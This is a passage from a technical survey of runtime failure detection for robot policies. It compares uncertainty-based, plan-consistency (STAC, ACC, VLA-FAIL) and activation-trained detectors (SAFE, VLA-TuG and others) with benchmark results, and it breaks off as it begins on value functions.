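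When only one action is possible, $\partial v / \partial x = -I/(1-s)$, so neighboring paths converge and the covariance is 0. In the obstacle example at $s = 0.5$ and $x = 0$, the derivative is 34, compared with −2 for a single action, so neighboring paths separate quickly. The formula gives $0.25 \times (34 + 2) = 9$, the variance of two equally likely end points at −3 and +3. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) uses a similar relation to map the uncertainty of generated images pixel by pixel.

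Rao and colleagues say that estimating that derivative for an action chunk can take the equivalent of tens of network evaluations. Their own score needs none, but it measures uncertainty only along the path it follows. If the uncertainty lies in one direction and the starting noise is at right angles to it, the path stays straight and the score is 0.

The team compared the score with the largest distance between any two chunks in a sampled batch. They used four VLAs and a small test network on up to three benchmarks each. The rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Leaving out the last generation steps often raised the correlation, because small differences there produce large changes in velocity that add little information. When the team chose the best cutoff for each setting after seeing the results, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.84.

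For failure detection, Rao and colleagues leave out only the last step. They tested the VLAs on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and also ran π0.5 on a real two-armed robot sorting medical supplies. ACE received 32 samples per plan in simulation and 16 on the robot. All thresholds aimed at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Over the nine settings, the scores caught the following shares of failures:

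| Score | Average | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 69% | 40% | 94% |
| Straightness of the path | 65% | 42% | 87% |
| ACE | 58% | 25% | 85% |
| Diff-DAgger's training loss | 55% | 16% | 86% |
| logpZO | 46% | 21% | 89% |
| Random network distillation | 45% | 20% | 85% |

A classifier trained on both failed and successful rollouts averaged 64 percent. Acceleration was not the best score in every test. For the GR00T N1.7 model on LIBERO, it detected 53 percent of failures, while ACE detected 68 percent. Rao and colleagues suspect that this model had too little training to learn a smooth velocity field. Even so, the overall result suggests that a monitor can get most of the benefit of sampling, and sometimes more, without the extra computation.

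In simulation, the median alarm came 18 to 34 plans before the end of the failed rollout. Failed rollouts tend to continue until the time limit, so an alarm can come well before the end without having predicted the failure. In one example, the score rose sharply only when a pitcher slipped from the gripper, at about the 21st plan, and the alarm came several plans later.

The score can also indicate which part of the robot is affected. When an operator covered the camera on the left wrist, the average score for the left arm's actions rose from 0.057 to 0.095 and triggered an alarm 1.2 seconds later. The right arm's score took 16.5 seconds to cross its own threshold.

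### Harmless variety and confident errors

All of these scores describe the actions of one policy with fixed weights. In the entropy formula, they estimate $H[p(a \mid o, \theta)]$ for a single $\theta$, which belongs to the aleatoric part. Lee and Har make the same point about VLAs, and Rao and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty. A larger batch of sampled actions makes the estimate more precise, but it can't show whether another network that fits the demonstrations equally well would act differently.

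Sampled actions often spread out when the policy encounters something it hasn't learned, which is why the scores can detect failures. But trained networks aren't guaranteed to behave this way, and variety among the demonstrators can produce even more spread. Rao and colleagues trained a small test network on some observations with one correct action and others with two. The sampled actions had an average standard deviation of 0.08 for an observation with one correct action, 0.75 for an observation with two, and 0.44 for an observation absent from training. Any threshold on this measure that flagged the unfamiliar observation would also flag the one with two correct actions. The team picked these observations as clear illustrations, so the numbers don't show how often this conflict occurs.

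Entropy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Four equally good routes add 2 bits per step to ACE, the same as an aimless spread over four neighboring cells.

Some false alarms reflect real difficulties. Rao and colleagues found that successful rollouts with alarms often included a pause or several attempts at a grasp before the policy recovered. An operator might want to know about these difficulties, even though the alarms count as errors in the evaluation.

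Confident errors are a more serious limitation because they can make a low score falsely reassuring. A policy whose samples all go left has an entropy of 0 even if left is wrong, and memorizing an action can produce this kind of agreement. Rao and colleagues also observed missed failures in tasks that need precision, when a robot had to press a small microwave button or fit a lid onto a blender. An error too small to stand out in the score was enough to fail. In another case, a VLA that was supposed to turn off a burner turned on a different one. The acceleration score stayed low because the policy had misinterpreted the instruction but had little uncertainty about the movement, and sampling more actions would probably have produced the same mistake.

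## Consistency between successive action plans

Comparing each plan with the previous one can show whether a policy keeps to one of two good routes or alternates between them, which samples drawn at a single moment can't show. If a policy predicts $h$ actions and the robot executes the first $k$, the remaining $h - k$ actions cover the same time steps as the first $h - k$ actions of the next plan. In PushT, with $h = 16$ and $k = 8$, actions 9 to 16 of one plan and actions 1 to 8 of the next are predictions for the same eight time steps.

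If the scene develops much as it did in the demonstrations, the two predictions should agree. If an object slips or the gripper misses it, the second prediction starts from a situation the first did not allow for, and the two may differ sharply.

### How STAC compares two plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a failure score on this idea and called it STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It works as follows:

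1. At time $t$, the policy samples a batch of chunks, and the monitor keeps the last $h - k$ actions of each.
2. The robot executes the first $k$ actions of one chunk.
3. At time $t + k$, the policy samples a new batch from the new observation, and the monitor keeps the first $h - k$ actions of each chunk.
4. The monitor computes a statistical distance between the two batches and adds it to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

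One distance that works well is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $x$ and $x'$ are random members of the old batch and $y$ and $y'$ of the new one,

$$D = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x, y)], \qquad \kappa(x, y) = e^{-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / \beta}.$$

The similarity $\kappa$ is 1 for identical actions and falls toward 0 as they move apart. In the obstacle example, where the good actions are −3 and +3 centimetres, setting $\beta = 9$ gives actions on opposite sides a similarity of 0.02. If both batches split evenly between left and right, $D$ is 0, even though many individual chunks disagree. If the old batch all goes left and the new one all goes right, $D$ is 1.96. If the old batch splits evenly and the new one all goes right, $D$ is 0.49.

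Agia and colleagues used 256 samples per plan when the demonstrations were strongly multimodal and 32 otherwise. They left out the gripper's open-or-close command because discrete values can distort the measured distance between plans. The score also needs enough time between plans for the scene to change. In PushT, STAC detected 95 percent of failures when the robot executed eight actions per plan, 78 percent with four and 61 percent with two.

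Adding up the distances lets the monitor detect mild but persistent jitter. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals in successful rollouts. Because the total never falls, this limits false alarms to about 5 percent of successful rollouts under the same conditions. However, longer rollouts also tend to reach higher totals, a problem researchers later examined in an audit of the team's released rollouts.

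### Sentinel and stalled progress

A stalled robot's plans may be consistent, so a consistency check can miss the failure. Agia and colleagues therefore divide failures into erratic behavior, which they detect with STAC, and lack of task progress, which they detect with a vision-language model. Their full monitor, Sentinel, runs both detectors and raises an alarm if either flags a failure.

The vision-language model receives a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It generates questions about the motion, answers them, and then classifies the rollout as "ok" or "failure". The video is needed to avoid false alarms. In a box-closing task, the three models tested wrongly flagged at least 93 percent of successes when given only the latest image, while GPT-4o flagged 9 percent when given video.

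In this task, two mobile arms fold down the three lids of a box, and the team changed the box's size to provoke failures. One set of changes caused mostly erratic failures and another mostly failures of progress. In a second simulated task, two arms lay a cloth over an object in an unfamiliar position. The team also tested a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. Each cell below gives the share of failures flagged, then the share of successes flagged:

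| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel (either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Box, mostly progress failures | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Real chair | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The real-world test had only ten failures and ten successes. On PushT, STAC ran without the vision-language model and was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90 percent.

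Combining STAC with a vision-language model helps most when one of the two detectors misses many failures. In the first box test, STAC alone missed almost none, so adding the vision-language model mainly added false alarms and lowered overall accuracy from 96 to 91 percent. The diffusion policy's own training loss reached 94 percent on the same test, so these failures could also be detected without comparing plans.

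Besides the policy's consistent plans, another reason for STAC's poor result on the covering task may be that it ignores the gripper command. The policy usually failed by releasing the cloth too early.

The vision-language model's alarms came late. In the altered box scenes with mostly erratic failures, its first alarm came on average 21.0 seconds into the 24-second limit, compared with 14.7 seconds for STAC. On the covering task, it took 12 of the 13 seconds available. These times exclude the wait for the model's answer, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o. The delay matters less for a stalled robot than for an erratic one, but an alarm in the last second or two is too late to save the attempt. Newer models may be more accurate than these, which date from 2024, but any model needs to observe the robot for some time before it can distinguish slow progress from none.

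Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Agia listed prediction as future work again in 2026. The Sentinel team labelled whole rollouts as successes or failures without marking when each failure began, so it is impossible to tell from the detection times how many alarms came before that point.

### Comparing two chunks instead of two batches

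A monitor can use less compute by comparing only the chunks that the policy already generates, without sampling batches. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) computes the mean squared difference between the new chunk and the plan combined from earlier ones. This also works for deterministic policies, which output a single chunk per observation and so have no spread to measure.

On six real tasks with a two-armed robot, the score had an average balanced accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative, a version of FAIL-Detect. This result depends on a very high threshold, because the score also spikes briefly in successful rollouts when the robot moves from one part of the task to the next. Balanced accuracy was 0.95 with the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores from individual time steps, but only 0.51 at the 95th. The robot runs at 30 steps per second,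 so about 30 of the 600 steps in a 20-second rollout would exceed the 95th percentile, and almost every success would be flagged as a failure.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested how early the signal appears by applying STAC-Single, which compares one action chunk with the next, to only the first quarter of each rollout. Across three VLAs in simulation, STAC-Single's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, which is some evidence that inconsistent plans can precede failure. But if the quarter refers to each rollout's own length, failed rollouts, which usually last longer, contribute more plans and have more chances to produce a high score.

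Squared differences also worked better than MMD in their tests. With the same small trained network on top, MMD on resampled chunks gave an AUROC of 0.58 on new tasks. Replacing MMD with squared differences raised this to 0.68, and comparing successive chunks instead of resampled ones raised it to 0.71, so most of the gain came from the choice of distance.

In 24 trials of two picking tasks on a real humanoid robot, STAC-Single was correct in only 1, where correct means raising an alarm on a failure or no alarm on a success. The detector that Huang and colleagues trained on plan consistency and the size of the actions was correct in 11. Neither result would be good enough for deployment, and 24 trials are too few to rank the methods reliably.

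### VLA-FAIL

Seligmann and colleagues combine a single-chunk comparison with a check for unfamiliar inputs. Their action-chunk consistency score (ACC) measures disagreement relative to the size of the planned movement. For plan number $t$, the raw score is

$$e_t = \frac{1}{D(h-k)} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{i=1}^{h-k} \big| a^{(t-1)}_{k+i,\,d} - a^{(t)}_{i,\,d} \big|,$$

where $D = 3$ for the three coordinates of the gripper's position. The term $v_d$ is the range that the new plan covers in coordinate $d$ during the overlap, with a small minimum so that noise doesn't inflate the score of a robot standing still. A disagreement of 0.5 centimetres therefore counts as 0.5 in a careful movement of 1 centimetre and as 0.05 in a reach of 10.

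Since successful policies also change their plans occasionally, the monitor smooths the score:

$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, e_t.$$

Smoothing delays the alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The smoothed score then takes the values 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34, so it crosses the threshold at the fourth inconsistent plan. If the robot executes ten actions per plan, the alarm comes 30 actions after the first inconsistent plan.

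The second part of VLA-FAIL is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from its training data. In a flow policy, these features also depend on the random starting noise, so the monitor always computes them from the same noise sample. It calculates a distance for each action in the chunk and takes the largest. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either part does.

Seligmann and colleagues also propose a timing measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. For each failed rollout, they take the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout's length, or 1 if there is no alarm. They average this over the failures, repeat the calculation for every useful threshold, and plot the averages against precision, the share of flagged rollouts that fail. The measure is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

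Precision on this curve ranges from the failure rate, which a monitor gets by flagging everything, to 1. The worst possible area therefore equals the policy's success rate, so areas from different tasks aren't directly comparable. Like TWA, the measure counts time from the start of the rollout. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to label a moment of failure because a policy that can retry may fail several times.

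They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks, including stacking blocks, filling a drawer and nesting cups. The averages for π0.5 over the six tasks are below. A higher precision–recall area means that a score separates failures from successes better.

| Score | Precision–recall area | Timing area |
|---|---|---|
| ACC alone | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| STAC | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.77 | 0.31 |
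| Last-layer distance alone | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Diff-DAgger's training loss | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ACE | 0.67 | 0.40 |

For this model, ACC alone detected failures as early as the combination did and separated them from successes better. The feature distance did better than ACC on some tasks, such as X-VLA filling the drawer, where its timing area was 0.19, against 0.33 for ACC. It tends to do better when a policy keeps repeating the same attempt or falls back on a default motion, since the plans may be consistent while the features are unusual.

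VLA-FAIL is also fast enough to run live, raising π0.5's computing time per plan from 77 to 78 milliseconds. STAC and ACE were too slow for that and had to score recorded rollouts. But a high area under the curve doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch most failures once its threshold is set. With thresholds set from only 20 successful rollouts, VLA-FAIL caught 89 percent of π0.5's failures in a toy kitchen but only 33 percent in a task with a toy mixer.

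The comparison with STAC is hard to interpret. With X-VLA, STAC had the worst possible timing area on five of the six real tasks, but it separated failures from successes almost perfectly with the same model on LIBERO-Plus. Such a large difference suggests that STAC's performance depends heavily on its settings, so these tests are weak evidence against comparing whole batches.

### Harmless switches and consistent mistakes

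When several actions are good, comparing batches of samples, as STAC does, and comparing single chunks, as ACC does, go wrong in different ways. Suppose a policy's samples split evenly between left and right, the robot starts to the right, and all the new samples then go right. STAC measures a distance of 0.49, even though the new chunk agrees with the executed one. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this is why ACC often did better than STAC. If the samples instead stay evenly split, STAC measures no change, but two single chunks have an even chance of going in opposite directions.

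Zheng and colleagues state the assumption behind single-chunk scores. If a small change in the observation changes the planned actions by at most $L$ times as much, and the observation changes by $\epsilon$ between plans, the squared disagreement between those plans should stay below about $L^2\epsilon^2$. This holds only in familiar states where the policy has essentially one way to act. Towel folding fits the assumption poorly because plans vary even in successful rollouts, and Zheng and colleagues' score missed half of the failures on that task.

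Successive plans can be compared only if they overlap. They don't when a policy outputs one action at a time, as OpenVLA does, or when the robot executes every chunk in full. For OpenVLA, Huang and colleagues instead use the difference between successive actions, which measures how abruptly the robot moves rather than whether it has kept to a plan. Seligmann and colleagues found that ACC gets worse as the overlap shrinks but is still somewhat useful when the plans share only one action.

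However much successive plans overlap, ACC cannot detect failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as when a robot confidently stops halfway through a task or ignores its instruction. The feature distance also misses these failures if the scene looks familiar. The VLA that turned on the wrong burner, for example, could have produced plans that each matched the previous one perfectly.

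Even when successive plans diverge, it is often because an error has already happened and the policy is revising its plan in response to new camera images. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, in which a robot places a cup in a tray, the score crossed its threshold when the failure began. An alarm at that moment can still be useful if the robot has time to try again.

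## Failure predictors trained on a policy's internal activations

A policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, may differ between failed and successful rollouts even when the policy's actions look normal in both. A small classifier can learn this difference from recorded successes and failures. *SAFE* established this approach for VLAs in 2025, and much of the later work uses a similar classifier but changes its training data or labels.

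### How SAFE works

Each time the policy plans, SAFE records the last-layer activations that the policy then turns into action tokens or a velocity. It reduces the several vectors from each plan to one, for example by averaging them. The only label is whether the rollout failed ($y = 1$) or succeeded ($y = 0$).

One version of the detector, SAFE-MLP, passes each vector $e_\tau$ through a two-layer network $g$, squashes the output to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid $\sigma$, and keeps a running total:

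$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)), \qquad L = \sum_i \Big[ y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1 - y_i) \sum_t s_t \Big].$$

The total cannot exceed $t$ after $t$ plans, so training pushes the scores of failed rollouts toward $t$ and those of successful rollouts toward 0. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one plan to the next and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its cross-entropy loss is $-\log s_t$ at every step of a failed rollout and $-\log(1 - s_t)$ at every step of a successful one. Either network trains in about a minute or less and adds under a millisecond per plan.

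The team tested both on tasks whose rollouts the detector had never seen. In simulation, they ran 50 rollouts of each LIBERO-10 task and held back three of the ten tasks. They also used SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robots, with one of four tasks held back for each robot. On a real arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held back three. Failed LIBERO rollouts always run to the time limit, so the team scored all rollouts of a LIBERO task at the length of the shortest one. The AUROCs were:

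| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, training tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | SAFE-LSTM, training tasks | SAFE-LSTM, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

On new simulated tasks, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78, about 4 points above the best distance-based detector. On new real tasks, it scored 0.64, also about 4 points above the best distance-based detector, but neither detector is accurate enough to rely on.

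A plot of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-10 suggests why the detector can transfer between tasks. Activations from failing rollouts clustered in one region, whatever the task. This policy usually fails by swinging the arm into odd positions, so the region may represent that behavior rather than failure in general. No such region appeared on the real robot, where failures were more varied.

The team also marked when a person would have stepped in. For π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE-MLP flagged 40 percent of the failures at the first step, long before that moment. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms can reflect only the task and the starting scene. They could help an operator decide not to start, but they don't show that the detector can recognize a failure as it develops. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped.

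### One label for a whole rollout

Suppose a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl. SAFE labels every step as a failure, including the good grasp. SAFE-MLP's loss worsens this mislabeling by giving early steps more weight, because each step's output counts toward the running total at that step and every later one. The output at step $\tau$ of a $T$-step rollout has weight $T - \tau + 1$, so in a 50-step rollout the first step counts 50 times as much as the last.

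The labels are correct if the monitor is meant to predict whether the rollout will fail, but wrong if it is meant to detect whether something has already gone wrong. With unlimited data and unweighted cross-entropy, the score for a good grasp would converge to the fraction of rollouts with such a grasp that later fail, which is close to what a value function estimates. With only a few dozen failures, however, the network can memorize incidental details of the failed rollouts. The methods proposed in 2026 differ mainly in whether they train the monitor to predict eventual failure or to detect that something has already gone wrong.

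### Locating the start of a failure

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* keeps one label per rollout but doesn't apply it to every step. Its main loss compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big).$$

Only the peak scores matter, so the network can give the harmless early steps low scores. An additional loss treats the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score as the failure onset and requires the average score after it to exceed the average before it by a margin $m_o$.

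If a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful one peaks at 0.4, the main loss with $m_r = 1$ is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6, so training pushes the peaks further apart. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at the third step, averaging 0.15 before it and 0.75 from then on. This difference of 0.6 exceeds $m_o = 0.5$, so the additional loss is 0.

The method had a higher balanced accuracy on new tasks than SAFE-MLP and logpZO in every setting:

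| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| π0.5, real cube tasks | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| π0.5, real kitchen tasks | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On VLABench, a simple nearest-neighbor distance reached 0.70, almost matching it. The clearest evidence that labeling matters is a control that gave every step the rollout's label and changed no other settings, which lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 points for both OpenVLA and π0. Comparing peaks provided most of the benefit, reaching 0.83 and 0.86 without the additional loss and 0.84 and 0.89 with it. The alarms tended to come near the annotated failure onset, as the training encourages.

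*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses a small number of human labels for individual steps. It first trains the detector on labels computed automatically from the policy's actions, by combining the disagreement between successive action chunks with the size of the planned movements. The partly trained detector then scores the rollouts, and a person marks when the failure begins in those where the detector is least certain, up to 15 percent of the total. Training then continues with these labels.

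The detectors were trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. AUROC was measured over individual steps, so a detector does well if it scores steps after a failure begins higher than normal steps. For π0, FailureSpot's better version reached 0.91, against 0.77 for SAFE-MLP. The lead was smaller for π0-FAST (0.86 against 0.82), and SAFE-LSTM was slightly ahead for OpenVLA (0.68 against 0.67).

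For π0, training only on the automatic labels gave a step-level AUROC of 0.31 on new tasks, well below chance, possibly because large movements raise the label while a stalled robot hardly moves. The same network trained only on human labels reached 0.62, so the automatic labels were still a useful starting point. Starting from SAFE's rollout labels and then adding human labels gave 0.80.

Ma and colleagues report that at the most accurate threshold, alarms came earlier on average than onsets. A few very early alarms could produce this result, so it doesn't show how many alarms came before the onset in the same rollout.

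### Learning from the steps before a failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train VLA-TuG, a recurrent failure detector similar to SAFE-LSTM. They label every step of a failed rollout up to the failure onset as a failure and discard the later steps. They argue that the later steps would teach the network to recognize rollouts that have already failed instead of those about to fail. A vision-language model marks the onsets, which costs about one cent per failed rollout.

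They also score the alarms against the onset. For each false-alarm rate from 0 to 40 percent, they measure the share of failures flagged at or before the onset, and then average these shares. A monitor that raised alarms at random on the first step would score 20 percent. The simulated tests included LIBERO-X, a benchmark from which the team used 218 tasks. They held back individual tasks, new combinations of familiar skills and objects, or entire skills such as pushing a button. The early-detection scores on held-out tasks, in percent, were:

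| Held-out tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 48 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47 | 51 | 39 | 45 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40 | 40 | 42 | 20 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47 | 41 | 46 | 26 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Real robot | 26 | 25 | 20 | Not tested |

VLA-TuG's advantage is clear only for new skills. FailureSpot does poorly on LIBERO-X, partly because its training rewards low scores before the onset of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues also had to reimplement FailureSpot from its paper because the code wasn't public.

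For comparison, VLA-TuG scored 67 to 75 percent on fresh rollouts of its simulated training tasks. Moving to new tasks therefore lowers the score more than any of these labeling choices raises it. On LIBERO-X, with a threshold meant to allow 10 percent false alarms, VLA-TuG flagged 53 percent of failures by their onset on its training tasks and raised false alarms in 9 percent of successes. On unseen tasks, it flagged 35 percent of failures by their onset and raised false alarms in 16 percent of successes.

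To isolate the effect of the labels, the team retrained the same network with different labeling schemes. On new skills, labeling every step of a failed rollout as a failure lowered the score from 39 to 22 percent, and labeling only the steps from just before the onset of failure to the end lowered it from 39 to 17 percent. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, all the labeling schemes scored between 45 and 52 percent, too close to separate given the variation between runs.

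An early alarm may reflect a difficult starting scene rather than a developing error, since an alarm on the first step counts as early. The types of failure suggest that some early alarms do detect developing errors. In 37 percent of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot acted on the wrong object, and the activations could plausibly show that choice before the gripper arrives. On the real robot, 57 percent of failures were failed grasps, which may depend on a few millimetres, and VLA-TuG's score of 26 percent was only slightly better than that of random alarms. SAFE-LSTM scores highest if the real-robot onset labels are moved one second later.

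### New scenes and reworded instructions

A detector may be used on rollouts that differ from its training rollouts, even when the task is the same. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare SAFE for this by placing irrelevant objects in the scene or rewording the instruction, then running the policy again. They use these additional rollouts both to train the detector and to set its threshold. They then test it on other changes, including new objects, clutter, different lighting and new starting positions.

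They measured performance with F1, which is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $FP$ counts false alarms and $FN$ missed failures. Averaged over nine threshold settings, the results were:

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

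The additional rollouts helped in every case. But for π0 on the real robot, a monitor that flagged every rollout would have had a much higher F1 of 0.73, which implies that about 58 percent of those rollouts failed. The gap is partly because F1 favors frequent alarms when failures are common, but SAFECAST still missed many failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report gains in the area under the ROC curve, for example from 0.26 to 0.38 for this policy. They calculated that area from only the nine threshold settings, so it isn't comparable with the AUROCs in the other studies.

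*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the detector information about what has changed. One classifier detects whether the first image and the instruction are unusual. Another assigns the change to one of seven types, such as camera position, lighting or wording. A logistic regression then estimates the risk of failure from the type of change, 14 statistics of the actions so far, and a compressed average of the policy's activations.

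They tested it with OpenVLA on 1,400 altered rollouts of ten simulated tasks, holding out one task at a time. Of these rollouts, 649 failed. After 60 of at most 220 actions, the AUROC was 0.85. Leaving out the activations lowered it to 0.79, so the actions and the type of alteration already accounted for much of the performance. The full predictor also scored higher than SAFE-MLP and ActProbe, which the team retrained on the same data.

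VLA-Scope would perform worse in use than this figure suggests, because Zhu and colleagues calculated it over all altered rollouts, including those the first classifier did not recognize as altered. That classifier missed 15 percent of altered rollouts overall and 39 percent of those with a changed object layout. The system gives no failure score to the rollouts it misses or to those in unaltered scenes, where policies can also fail.

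### Features with names

The detectors described so far provide a score but little explanation. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, first break the activations into parts that people can name. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $u_i$, most of them switched off at any moment:

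$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ at zero. A direction gets a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if that description is true at least 90 percent of the time when the direction is active, including in rollouts not used to choose the name. The monitor tracks which named directions are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch, and passes this record to a logistic regression. Training uses only the part of each failed rollout from the onset of failure onward.

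Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If "gripper will close next" was active while "gripper near the bowl" was not, the policy selected the closing action before its activations indicated that the bowl was within reach. To test whether such features affect OpenVLA's actions, the team forced them on, and the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. But written diagnoses based on the features identified the failure type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

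The named features detected failures about as well as the full activations. For π0.5 in simulation, using named features instead of full activations raised the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.991 and lowered false alarms from 6 to 3 percent of successes. The main gain from named features is therefore a partial explanation.

The same method did much worse on a real robot. With named features, the AUROC was 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and it was about as low with the full activations. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their operator stopping the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, which meant that only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failed recording came after the failure began. In the OpenVLA simulations, where a failed rollout continues to the time limit, the share was 64 to 66 percent.

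The smaller number of real rollouts doesn't seem to be the cause, because the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when the team reduced the OpenVLA data to the same number. Cutting the simulated failures off two seconds after onset would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, much of the high accuracy in simulation comes from data recorded after the robot has already failed.

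The alarm times support this. For π0.5 in simulation, the median alarm came 10 steps after the onset of failure. For OpenVLA, only 7 to 21 percent of the best version's alarms came before the onset, depending on the task set. The onset may also be later than the physical error, because a missed grasp counts as a failure only after a set share of successful rollouts have completed that stage. On the real stove task, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. Its alarms typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, at about the moment of failure. Such an alarm may still come before the failure becomes irreversible.

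### The cost of collecting failures

Collecting failures on a real robot takes time and can cause damage. *SAFE*'s real-robot dataset required 390 failures, though unreliable policies produce many during ordinary testing. Labeling takes little work if a vision-language model can mark when each failure begins. Simulation can reduce the risk of damage, and Rajaprakash and colleagues found that training the predictor in simulation and setting its threshold with real rollouts worked better than using real rollouts alone.

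Stopping a robot early for safety shortens the recording, which is a problem for detectors that learn from the period after a failure begins. Early stopping shouldn't affect VLA-TuG, which discards that period. But VLA-TuG also did poorly on new tasks with a real robot, so longer recordings of failed rollouts would probably not be enough to predict failures on such tasks.

It is hard to tell from these studies how much training on failed rollouts helps, because most of the distance-based detectors in their comparisons also learned from them. STAC-Single, which compares successive action chunks, needs no training. In the three simulated settings of *SAFE* where both methods apply, its AUROC on new tasks averaged 0.74, compared with 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. On the real robot, STAC-Single scored 0.38 and SAFE-MLP 0.64. In the tests of Rao and colleagues, however, the acceleration score caught more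 failures than a classifier trained on both successes and failures. Failure data can help, but a good score computed without it may do just as well.

Trained predictors are most likely to miss types of failure that their training recordings don't cover. In the cup-stacking task of Ahmed and colleagues, the best monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. The operator had stopped the first-cup failures before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to recognize. A detector trained only on successes doesn't need examples of failures, but it would still miss a bad grasp that looked like a good one.

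## Predicting failure with value functions and world models

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even a good grasp that came before the robot dropped the object. A value function avoids this by estimating the probability of eventual success from each state. A world model makes a more detailed prediction of what the robot's cameras will show after the planned actions.

### Learning from the next estimate

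Let $h_t$ be everything observed up to step $t$, and let $y$ be 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. The value is $V(h_t) = P(y = 1 \mid h_t)$, and $1 - V$ can serve as a failure score. If the true chance of success given $h_t$ is $p$ and the monitor predicts $f$, the expected squared error is $(f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$, which is smallest when $f = p$. The value function is therefore the prediction that minimizes expected squared error against the outcome.

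Monte Carlo training moves every estimate in a rollout toward the final outcome. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this only at the last step, $T$, and moves each earlier estimate toward the one that follows it:

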